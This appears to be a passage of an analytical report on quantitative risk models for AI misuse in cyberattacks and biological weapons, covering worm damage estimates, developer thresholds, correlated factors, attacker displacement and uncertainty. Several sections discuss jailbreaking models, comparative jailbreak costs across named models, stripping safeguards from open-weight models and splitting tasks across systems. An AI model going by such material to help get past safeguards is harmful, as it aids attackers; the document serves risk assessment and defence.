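All of these results assume that attackers can get any help the AI is capable of giving. The team left out a factor for the probability that attackers get past the safeguards, because determined users could still jailbreak the best models. It also left out any new defences. It advises against using its exact figures for decisions and offers them for other experts to correct. The simulated experts' range for ransomware at small firms with 2025 AI, about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, is wide enough to support that advice.

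### A model of one rare attack

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) model a much narrower danger, worms that spread from computer to computer by themselves and destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017, and that the worst plausible versions might have caused about $100 billion.

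A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked break-in methods that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in both worms. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the hard part is developing an "elite exploit", a method that works against widely used software, requires no mistake by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. Many people might be willing to release a worm if they had one. Individual hackers released worms regularly between 1998 and 2005, before better security made it much harder.

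The model estimates capability and willingness separately, then multiplies the resulting probability of an attack by the damage. It counts only the damage from the first major worm in a year, so expected damage rises less than proportionally with willingness. Suppose that AI gives 250 hackers the ability to build a worm, that 1 percent of them would release one in a given year, and that the average worm does $5 billion of damage. The expected number of worms is 2.5, the chance of at least one is 92 percent, and the expected damage from the first is $4.6 billion. If only 0.1 percent were willing, the expected damage would be $1.1 billion, so a tenfold error in willingness changes the estimate by a factor of about four.

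Halstead and Righetti got their real inputs from their own analysis and from a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round. They compared a world without further AI progress to one in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

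According to the risk model, the second world would suffer roughly $1 billion to $10 billion more damage a year from the first major worm. Survey respondents also estimated the total directly. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of expected damage from all worms rose by a factor of two to five, to tens of billions of dollars. They disagreed widely about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are.

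These figures depend on AI reaching the stated level of ability. The median expert expected that in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates too late. They have not studied Mythos in depth, but find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would already reach that level.

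SaferAI's method would be hard to apply to such a worm if no comparable attack had ever happened, because the baseline would be zero attackers and zero attempts, and zero multiplied by any uplift is zero. Halstead and Righetti can avoid this problem because there have been worms before and because they ask how many people would be capable of attacking, rather than how many already do.

### Adding the conditions of release

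Halstead and Righetti's main scenario assumes that anyone can download the AI and run it without safeguards. Their respondents thought that keeping it on the developer's servers behind safeguards would reduce the risk, as would giving defenders four months' early access, but they disagreed about how much. Anterola and colleagues include such choices in the formula as a multiplier:

harm under release condition *r* = *s_r* × harm under public access

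Public access through a developer's API has an *s_r* of 1. Restricting access to vetted customers should bring it below 1. Publishing the model for download can push it above 1, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

For Mythos Preview, the estimated harm with public access was $67.9 billion a year. To reduce it below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what the public API would give them. Anterola and colleagues present this as a target for auditors to test and do not claim that any existing scheme meets it. All their cyber inputs are illustrative guesses, and they cite no source for the multipliers. Better values would require data on how often identity checks fail, how often users evade monitoring or jailbreak the model, and how well the developer protects accounts and the model itself from theft.

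A single multiplier can also hide that a safeguard works better against some attackers than others. The two lowest attacker tiers account for $49.65 billion of the total and the upper three for $18.25 billion. Suppose that vetting customers stops 99 percent of the harm from the lower tiers but only half of the harm from the upper ones. About $9.6 billion would remain, or 14 percent of the total, nearly all of it from skilled attackers. An auditor who tested the vetting only with amateurs and applied the result to everyone would report a multiplier of 0.01 instead of 0.14.

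The estimate also doesn't include the benefits of AI to defenders. Anterola and colleagues believe that defensive AI is most mature against common crimes committed by the lower tiers, such as phishing. Preventing half the added harm from the lower tiers would reduce the total to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it would leave the $18.25 billion from the upper tiers.

The paper makes only one strong claim about its dollar figures, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. It uses an outside estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added harm runs from about $14 billion to $136 billion a year. Even with the lowest cybercrime estimate, the claim holds if AI adds more than 1 percent to cybercrime costs. The central figures assume almost 14 percent, so the guess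 about uplift could be much too high without changing the conclusion.

### Why biology has no comparable figure

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties. They do not estimate the number of attempts or the harm per success, because they judge the evidence too limited for a defensible number. Instead, they divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and examine where AI might help.

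Some stages of misuse mainly require information, which a language model can supply, while others require materials, equipment or skills that people learn by doing. Most tests measure the informational stages, and no agreed test exists for some of the later stages with the most serious consequences.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can make AI's help look less important than it is. In an invented example, an attack has two informational stages, each with a 30 percent chance of success, and four practical stages, each with a 10 percent chance. The overall chance of success is 9 in a million. If AI raised the chance for both informational stages to 90 percent, the overall chance would still be tiny, at 81 in a million, but expected harm would rise ninefold. With 50 attempts a year and a million deaths per success, expected deaths would rise from 450 to 4,050 a year.

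Multiplying the stage probabilities can also understate the risk when attackers have several ways through a stage. If each of three independent routes works 10 percent of the time, an attacker who can try all three gets through 27 percent of the time. An analyst who modelled only one route would underestimate the overall chance of success by a factor of almost three. Anterola and colleagues therefore combine the probabilities of alternative routes before multiplying across stages.

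### What trials contribute

The SaferAI team would ideally measure the success term by comparing how people perform with and without AI. Such trials are expensive, cover only existing models and cannot include a state's best hackers attacking a weapons manufacturer, though they are easier to run with beginners.

In February 2026, researchers reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted practical biology laboratory work, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, which corresponds to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few completions, AI could plausibly have done anything from cutting the chance of completion by nearly 80 percent to almost tripling it.

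The results for individual tasks were somewhat more informative. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. In a model that multiplies many steps, the interval becomes so wide that it is almost useless. For a project of five such tasks with the same ratio, the central estimate would be a fivefold gain, but the interval would run from about 0.2 to more than 120.

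The trial is still a useful warning against relying on written tests. The gain from AI may be much smaller in laboratory work than in Anthropic's two-day planning exercise, because laboratory work also depends on practical skill. But the novices used models that are now more than a year old, and their results are weak evidence about experts, so an analyst should not use 1.4 as the uplift from a current model.

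For cyberattacks, some of the best evidence comes from AI systems working alone. Anterola and colleagues use tests in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model had done so before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 3 to 56 percent. Models also do better when testers allow them more computing power.

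Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated network for one of the middle tiers in their total, though they acknowledge that these results do not directly measure success against real companies. How much the success rates differ is unknown. The simulated rate also cannot be compared directly with the 6.4 percent success rate that SaferAI estimates for a gang, because the gang faces different targets and must also steal and encrypt files.

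### What developers publish

Developers could put their own evidence into these formulas, but the thresholds they publish are mostly in words. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to that of a risk model. Its cyber threshold, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no amount. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting serious software flaws without human help. Anthropic removed its undefined cyber category from its safety policy in February 2026. None of the cyber or biological thresholds in the comparison includes a number of attackers or a probability of success.

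For biological weapons, Anthropic's policy calls for a compelling argument that a model does not significantly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe, but it does not specify in advance which test results would settle the question. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed even the lower of its two thresholds, but it kept the protections for that threshold as a precaution. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" level for biology without definitive evidence. Anthropic's February risk report was also qualitative.

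Precaution of this kind does not require a number, but without one, outsiders find it hard to check whether a developer's safeguards are strong enough or to compare two developers. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk and introduced safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better in the simulated attack, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for it to cross, though Halstead and Righetti note that Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong cyber safeguards.

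Anterola and colleagues propose a shared trigger for extra safeguards that does not rely on their dollar estimates. A model would reach it when tests showed, with a stated statistical confidence, that the model could sometimes complete the whole simulated attack. Testers would fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance. Outsiders could check such a rule now, but no authority could yet enforce it across companies.

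### Multiplying guesses or asking for the total

One objection to SaferAI's work, raised on the online forum LessWrong, was that asking experts directly for the total would work better than multiplying many guesses. Small errors in the same direction can compound. If experts underestimated the chance of success at each of the nine ransomware steps by 10 percent, their estimate of the overall chance would be 61 percent too low. Someone who knew roughly how many firms suffer ransomware attacks each year might do better by starting from that number.

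This objection is serious for common crimes, where victim surveys and payment records provide a total. SaferAI's own check against worldwide ransoms uses such a total. But for new or rare attacks, experts have no total to recall. They would have to estimate one from assumptions about who might attack and how, and nobody else could see where those assumptions were wrong.

SaferAI's main argument for separate factors is that they show experts exactly where they disagree. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, for example, the typical respondent in each group arrived at a total of the same order of magnitude, but respondents disagreed sharply about the willingness of states and the abilities of mid-level attackers. Asking only for the total would have missed these disagreements. The totals might also have agreed by luck, with one respondent's high estimate of willingness cancelling a low estimate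 of capability.

Separate factors are also easier to update. If a developer's new identity checks kept out most amateurs, an analyst could change the figures for the lowest tier and leave the rest alone. An analyst with only a direct estimate would have to ask the experts again. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses hardly change, its builders know to revise it. This is a reason to use numbers rather than words, but it applies equally to a direct estimate.

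Halstead and Righetti used both methods because they did not fully trust their model. The results are broadly compatible, but they measure different things, since the model covers the first major worm and the direct question about damage covers all worms in a year. The respondents had also read an earlier version of the report before answering, so their totals were not an independent check. A better test would be to ask one group of experts for the factors and another for the total, without showing either group the other's answers. It would use a type of attack common enough for the next year's losses to show which group was closer.

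## When the factors depend on one another

Even if every factor in a risk model is right on average, multiplying the averages can give the wrong total. For the adversarial share *p* and the adversarial success rate *s*,

E[*ps*] = E[*p*] E[*s*] + Cov(*p*, *s*)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when *p* and *s* tend to rise together. The product of the averages is then too low. When one tends to rise as the other falls, the covariance is negative and the product is too high.

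Suppose that 95 percent of the time, one in 10,000 queries to the invented service is adversarial, and 1 percent of those queries succeed. The other 5 percent of the time, a universal jailbreak is circulating. More people want to try it, so the adversarial share rises to one in 1,000, and 80 percent of those queries succeed.

| Period | Share of the time | Adversarial share *p* | Success rate *s* | *p* × *s* |
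|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 95% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Jailbreak circulating | 5% | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Average over time | 100% | 0.000145 | 0.0495 | 0.000041 |

Multiplying the average share by the average success rate gives about 0.0000072, but the true average of their product is 0.000041, nearly six times higher. At a billion queries a day, the operator would expect about 7,200 harmful responses to adversarial users per day but would average 41,000. About 98 percent of the harmful responses would come on the 18 or so days a year when the jailbreak was circulating.

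The mixture formula still works here if *s* is the success rate of the queries that adversarial users send. More than a third of those queries arrive while the jailbreak is circulating, so that rate is 28 percent, and 0.000145 × 0.28 gives the right answer. An operator who runs a red-team test every week and averages the results gets 5 percent instead, because the average gives weeks with few adversarial queries as much weight as weeks with many.

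The mistake also affects decisions. If the developer halved the success rate in quiet periods, the product of the averages would fall by 10 percent, but the true total would fall by only 1 percent. Blocking jailbreaks twice as fast would halve the true total.

### Skill, bans and the lure of an easy target

A shared attack method can make the risk estimate wrong even if it attracts no new adversaries. Suppose the adversarial share stays constant and an attacker needs two harmful responses on the same day, with one try at each. If each try succeeds about 5 percent of the time on average, squaring that rate gives a chance of about 0.25 percent that both succeed. But the second request is likely to succeed on the same days as the first, so the true average chance is 3.2 percent, about 13 times as high.

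If easy success attracts more attackers, a model with a fixed number of attempts will underestimate the harm from a weak system. Clymer and colleagues' simulation of a jailbreak after release has this limitation. Murray and colleagues try to avoid it by asking experts both whether AI would let existing attackers do more and whether it would entice less sophisticated people to attack.

A model with fixed attempts can also undervalue good defences, because some attackers give up. *Defensive Sufficiency* provides a formula for this. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender first decides how much to invest, and an attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker wants to find it before the defender does, and benefits until the defender repairs it. If the defender discovers flaws at a rate *m* and repairs them at a rate *μ*, an attacker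 who chooses the most profitable level of effort gets in with probability

1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*)

or never, if *mμ* is at least *θ*. The threshold *θ* is higher when a flaw is worth more to the attacker or searching is more productive, and lower when searching costs more.

Suppose *θ* is 100 and both of the defender's rates are 5 a year, so the attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting in. If the defender doubled both rates and the attacker kept searching just as hard, the chance would fall to 33 percent. In the model, however, searching is no longer profitable, so the attacker stops and the chance falls to zero. Real attackers may misjudge the odds or care about something other than profit, so it is probably too optimistic to assume they would stop completely.

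Bans can have the opposite effect and make an estimate too low. In the earlier example, beginners send 95,000 queries a day and succeed 1 percent of the time, while experts send 5,000 and succeed 81 percent of the time. If bans remove four fifths of the beginners' queries but miss the experts, who hide better, adversarial queries fall from 100,000 to 24,000 a day. An operator who still used the old average success rate of 5 percent would expect daily successes to fall from 5,000 to 1,200. They would fall only to 4,240, because almost 18 percent of the remaining queries succeed.

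Here the share and the success rate move in opposite directions. If the operator averaged each over two months, one before the bans and one after, and multiplied the averages, it would estimate about 7,000 successes a day. The true average is 4,620.

Skilled attackers may also aim at larger harms. Suppose each success by a beginner does $100 of harm and each success by an expert does $10,000. The average harm per success, weighted by all adversarial queries, is $595, and multiplying it by the 5,000 daily successes gives about $3 million a day. The true total is $40.6 million, because experts obtain most of the successes. The estimate would instead be too high if the people who were best at jailbreaking mostly did it for fun.

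The same problem can occur within a single attack. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and complete each of five stages 90 percent of the time, while the other half complete each stage only 10 percent of the time. The average completion rate for each stage is 50 percent, and multiplying the five averages gives an overall success rate of about 3 percent. The actual rate is almost 30 percent, and nearly all the attackers who succeed are skilled.

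An analyst can avoid this error by considering who is left at each stage. After the first stage, nine in ten of the remaining attackers are skilled, so the right probability for the second stage is 82 percent. Anterola and colleagues, like SaferAI, define their stage probabilities this way, but they acknowledge neglecting correlation between stages and do not adjust the probabilities for the attacker's tier. Murray and colleagues suggest that in detailed models, experts who estimate small steps separately may each imagine a different kind of attack, so the combined figures may not describe any attack that could happen.

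### Attackers who can choose between systems

An attacker who gives up on one AI system may turn to another. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested several leading models with the same set of attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking the models varied more than a hundredfold. A random search found a widely effective jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They warn that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could shop around for another model.

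Attackers succeed more often when they know which service is weakest and target it. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts on three services, where 2, 10 and 40 percent of attempts succeed. About 173 attempts succeed if they are spread evenly, but 400 succeed if all the attackers know which service is weakest and target only that one.

| Change | Fewer successes if attempts are spread evenly | Fewer successes if attackers pick the weakest service |
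|---|---|---|
| Strongest service halves its rate, from 2% to 1% | 3 | 0 |
| Weakest service cuts its rate from 40% to 10% | 100 | 300 |

An analyst who ignored which services attackers choose would underestimate the total harm and the value of fixing the weakest service, and would overestimate the value of improving a service that attackers already avoid.

A developer can't tell from its own records how much harm its safeguards prevent, because those records don't show what happens to attempts that move to other services. Suppose new safeguards stop 1,000 attempts on one service, 400 of which would have succeeded. If 700 of the 1,000 move to another service where 30 percent succeed, 210 attacks still do harm, and the safeguards have prevented 190 successes. A developer using only its own records would estimate 400.

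Some displaced attackers will download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. Many people lack the skill or incentive to do this, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies highly motivated malicious actors as a concern. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can centrally monitor these models. A developer cannot tell whether a banned attacker who disappears from its logs gave up or switched to a downloaded model.

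Attackers can also use more than one system. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers an attacker who works with an unsafe model and passes some tasks to a commercial one. An analyst who attributed the whole attack to one system would misjudge how much each contributed.

Displacement also complicates the meaning of uplift, because the baseline for one system should include the help attackers could get from rival systems. Suppose three developers release equally capable and equally unprotected models. Each can correctly claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, since attackers would use the other two, yet the three models together may cause a great deal of harm. Anterola and colleagues find that the companies recognise this problem. Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind states that its framework will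 reduce society's risk effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

AI research has begun to treat attackers as people who make choices. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes applying Stackelberg security games to AI oversight. In these games, a defender spreads limited resources across several targets, and an attacker observes the defences before choosing a target. Analysts have used them to plan patrols against poaching and illegal fishing, among other things.

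*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios based on game theory, includes one in which two competing AI laboratories each decide whether to enforce strict safeguards. If only one is strict, most of the malicious users go to the other, along with profitable customers whose requests are borderline. Each laboratory gains by loosening its safeguards whatever the other does, although both would rather they were both strict than both lax. The scenario illustrates why displacement could weaken safeguards across an industry, but it is invented and gives no figure for how many users would move, which a risk model would need.

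### The case against multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Terrorism analysts had this argument years before AI developers did. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised the product formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. He argued that it ignores correlations between its factors, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, and that the scores do not show a defender how best to divide a budget. He also considered the three inputs subjective and ambiguous.

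SaferAI's cyber models show why adding risks can be difficult. One of the nine scenarios covers gangs that steal passwords and sell them. The harm depends on what the buyers do, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes only the use of stolen passwords in ransomware attacks. It suggests later linking the password model to a ransomware model. Anyone adding up the risks from linked models would have to avoid counting the same ransomware losses twice.

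Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the formula, calling expected loss a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and estimating that of a natural disaster. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to the risk assessment. If terrorists avoid the attacks that experts rank as most likely, because they expect strong defences there, the ranking becomes wrong. If they choose whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true, even a random one.

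A public ranking of AI models by how easily they break might send attackers to the weakest model, or it might embarrass its developer into fixing it first.

Brown and Cox also point out that the chance of success depends on the attacker's patience. In the example at the start of this section, an attacker who strikes at a random time has about a 5 percent chance of success, while one who waits for the jailbreak has an 80 percent chance against the same system and safeguards.

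Their most detailed example concerns what an attacker can learn in advance. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has 60 percent, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. An analyst who multiplied the usual factors would expect the attacker to choose B and spend the whole budget defending against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40 percent chance of learning that it won't and switching to A.

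| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender partly protects against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row follows Brown and Cox's assumption that the attacker picks A when both plans would work. They recommend a robust choice, which here means the option whose worst case is least bad. Under that rule, a defender who did not know which row applied would partly protect against both plans. On a chat service, an attacker can often use a few queries to find out whether a method works, so the lower rows are probably the better guide.

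In their last example, good records of past attacks mislead the defender because they do not show which attackers were elite and which were ordinary.

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

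Method B works about twice as often as method A for both groups, but A looks four times as dangerous to the defender only because elite attackers used it far more. If the defender strengthens defences against A and attackers switch to B, those who switch will roughly double their chance of success.

The example is a valid warning, but it doesn't explain why elite attackers would choose A in 1,000 of their 1,011 attacks if they knew that B worked 91 percent of the time. Perhaps chances to use B were rare, or A did more damage. In either case, fewer attackers might switch, or the switch might do less harm, than one would expect from the success rates.

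### How far the replies go

Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take into account what only the terrorists know, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice, and neither side measured that.

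One way to handle this dependence is to divide the problem into scenarios within which the factors hardly vary. An operator in the opening example could estimate about 1,000 harmful responses a day without a jailbreak and 800,000 with one, then weight the two figures by how often each situation occurs, which gives the correct 41,000. SaferAI's separate scenarios for each kind of attacker, target and method should remove much of the dependence between skill, success and harm. Murray and colleagues also avoid steps whose outcome would make the attacker follow a different sequence of steps.

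Scenarios handle only the kinds of dependence an analyst has thought of. They also do not predict how attackers will move between scenarios. Separating elite from ordinary attackers would give Brown and Cox's defender the right success rates, but the defender would still have to guess how many attackers would switch to method B.

Attacker-defender models are meant to answer that question. Cox recommends that the defender work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the least harm. The comparison of the three AI services is a very small version of this calculation. The US National Research Council took a compatible view in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, its review of the government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment. The review concluded that event trees, which multiply probabilities along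 a chain of events, are not enough on their own to model intelligent adversaries.

Defenders rarely have the information these models require, such as what attackers want, what they know and what resources an attack takes. Standard game theory usually assumes that both sides know the structure of the game. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis, which combines game theory with risk analysis and drops that assumption. The defender must then separately estimate the attacker's aims and beliefs, which may be no easier than estimating the probability of an attack. For AI misuse, a rough attacker-defender model may still be worth building, because even a crude guess about displacement is better than assuming there is none.

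A more modest reply is that the product formula is useful for comparing options, even if it forecasts badly. Anterola and colleagues use their figures for such comparisons, expressing in a common unit what different companies' thresholds imply. They do not want the calculation to determine whether a company releases a model. Comparisons work well when the options leave attackers' behaviour unchanged. If a developer tests two malware filters on the same recorded attacks, an error in the estimated number of attackers affects both results equally and does not change which filter looks better.

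Comparisons between options can fail when one of them changes who attacks. The bans described above prevent only 760 successes a day, while a filter that cut the experts' success rate from 81 to 60 percent would prevent 1,050. But the bans remove 76 percent of adversarial queries, so an analyst using the old average success rate would expect them to prevent 3,800 successes a day and would wrongly rank them above the filter.

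## Which inputs are measurable and which decide the result

Even if an analyst handled every link between the factors correctly, they would still be multiplying good measurements by guesses. The widths in the table are rough judgments, and each applies in both directions unless it describes a range.

| Input | Who can measure it | How directly | Typical uncertainty | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
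| Query volume *V* | The operator | Counts queries in its own records | A few percent for the operator, a factor of two for others | Only against what the operator publishes |
| Benign failure rate *r* | The operator | Grades a random sample | 20 percent with about 100 known failures, otherwise often just an upper bound | Not without real traffic |
| Harm per benign failure *h_b* | The operator, if it follows up a sample of users | Indirectly, because the harm happens elsewhere | Perhaps a factor of ten | Partly, through complaints and court cases |
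| Adversarial share *p* | The operator | Corrects the flags of an imperfect classifier | A factor of ten or more | No |
| Adversarial success rate *s* | The operator, red teams and government institutes | Tests imitation attacks | A factor of two to five | Yes, with access to the model |
| Harm per adversarial success *h_a* | Police, insurers and victims, who each see a part | Extrapolates from past crimes or asks experts | A factor of ten to 100 | Partly for common crimes, hardly at all for rare disasters |
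| Baseline risk | Researchers who study crime | Surveys victims or asks experts | A tenfold range for worldwide cybercrime, no defensible figure for biological attacks | Yes for common crimes |

The success rate is the only service-specific input that outsiders can test themselves, which may be one reason so much public evidence about AI misuse consists of red-team results. However, another input affects the total more.

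### How the uncertainty adds up

The adversarial term is the product of *V*, *p*, *s* and *h_a*. Suppose the uncertainty about each one is log-normal, with standard deviations measured in powers of ten. A standard deviation of 1 then means the true value has about a two in three chance of being within a factor of ten of the central estimate. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add.

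With invented standard deviations of 0.02 for volume, 0.7 for share, 0.4 for success and 1.0 for harm, the total variance is

0.0004 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 1.00 ≈ 1.65

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this, or about 1.28. A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, which is about 2.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 130. For the invented service's central estimate of $5 million a day, the interval runs from about $38,000 to $650 million a day.

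| Input | Standard deviation, in powers of ten | 90% interval for this input | Share of total variance | 90% interval for the total if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.02 | 8 percent either way | Almost 0% | A factor of 130 either way |
| Adversarial share | 0.7 | A factor of 14 | 30% | A factor of 59 |
| Success rate | 0.4 | A factor of 4.5 | 10% | A factor of 102 |
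| Harm per success | 1.0 | A factor of 44 | 61% | A factor of 21 |

Perfect red teaming would narrow the interval for total harm only from a factor of 130 to a factor of 102, while halving the standard deviation of harm per success would narrow it to a factor of 36. An operator that wants a better estimate of total harm should therefore spend any additional money on studying what happens after attacks succeed rather than on measuring the success rate more precisely.

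Multiplying all the high ends together and all the low ends together would give a wider interval than this one, a factor of about 3,000 either way, because it assumes that every error goes in the same direction. Partly correlated errors give an interval between the two. If the errors in share and success had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be about 190.

The $5 million here is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. Expected harm is an average, and a few very high possible values pull it up. For a log-normal distribution this wide, the average is about 80 times the median, or $400 million a day, though there is only a 7 percent chance that the true figure is that high. The average therefore depends mostly on the extreme cases, which have the least evidence. An operator that reports only an average, or only a median, leaves out most of what a regulator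 needs to know.

### Published sensitivity analyses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* shows the same skew. For ransomware at small and medium firms, the average total harm in the human experts' estimates lay above the middle half of their distribution. The report also measures how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in its nine models by comparing the distribution of total harm before and after fixing that factor. The larger the change, the more an analyst would learn from knowing that factor. Unlike in the invented example, all four factors (actors, attempts, success and damage) contributed about equally.

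The difference probably comes from how narrow the scenarios are. Damage from one kind of ransomware attack on one size of firm varies much less than *h_a* for a public chat service, which covers everything from pranks to disasters. The SaferAI team also suspects that its method handles extreme damage badly, because experts find it hard to allow for rare catastrophes when giving a plausible range. If so, damage should account for more of the uncertainty than the analysis found.

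The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. They also disagreed more about quantities when they considered more capable AI, so these estimates are likely to be least precise for the models that worry people most.

The widths of the ranges are also uncertain. An expert whose best guess is far from everybody else's has some reason to give a wide range. The team found that the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of the expert's range was between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were apparently much too sure of themselves, or not sure enough. If the standard deviation for harm in the invented example were 1.5 instead of 1.0, the total would be uncertain by a factor of more than 600 either way.

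Anterola and colleagues tested their cyber estimate by changing a few inputs at a time. When they varied two stages of a mid-tier attack across plausible ranges, its chance of success ranged only from about 5 to 12 percent. The estimate of worldwide cybercrime matters more than either stage because all their dollar figures are proportional to it. They have not yet carried the uncertainty in all their inputs through to the total, so their published figures are single values without a proper interval.

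### Comparing two versions of a system

Developers can often make a decision without knowing the total. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its safeguards reduces harm. If the two versions would have the same traffic, the same attackers and the same harm per success, then

harm with new version / harm with old version = *s*(new) / *s*(old)

The other three factors cancel, which removes about 90 percent of the variance in the example. Much of the uncertainty about *s* cancels too, because a red team less skilled than real attackers will probably underestimate both success rates. Suppose tests on the same attacks show that the new version halves the success rate, and that this ratio is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. The developer can then be fairly confident that harm will fall by between 25 and 67 percent, without knowing whether halving it would save $19,000 or $325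 million a day.

Red teaming is most useful here, but the cancellation fails if the new version changes anything else. A more capable model might let half as many attacks through but make each success three times as harmful. Harm would then rise by 50 percent, although a developer looking only at the red-team results would see an improvement. A cheaper model might attract more users, and new safeguards might change who attacks, as bans do when they remove only beginners.

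The benign term does not cancel either. Suppose a new version halves adversarial harm but doubles the $10,000 a day of harm to ordinary users. The new version is better only if adversarial harm was already more than $20,000 a day. The distribution above gives about a 97 percent chance of that, so the developer could still decide, but the answer now depends on *p* and *h_a* as well as *s*.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models. It exempts a developer from some duties, including independent outside testing, for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible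 differences, and the developer must have no other reason to think the risk has materially increased.

The rule does not specifically require the two models to have similar numbers of users or attackers, although the last condition could cover a large change. Comparing the models' risks also does not establish that the reference model's risk is low. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference without a full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or fully assess the new model.

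### Break-even tests and upper bounds

A comparison cannot show whether an improvement is worth its price. Suppose a filter would halve the adversarial success rate but cost the operator $100,000 a day in computing and lost customers. The filter is worthwhile if adversarial harm exceeds $200,000 a day. With a billion queries a day, a 5 percent success rate and $1,000 of harm per success, harm exceeds that amount when more than one query in 250,000 is adversarial. If the operator's estimates of the adversarial share range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, it should buy the filter and doesn't need a more exact estimate, because even the lowest one is above the threshold.

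This conclusion is less secure than it looks because it treats the harm per success as known. If that harm were $23, the low end of its 90 percent interval, the break-even share would be about one query in 5,600, well inside the operator's range. A fairer test varies all four inputs and gives an 86 percent chance that adversarial harm exceeds $200,000 a day. The operator would probably still buy the filter, but evidence of very low harm per success could change that decision.

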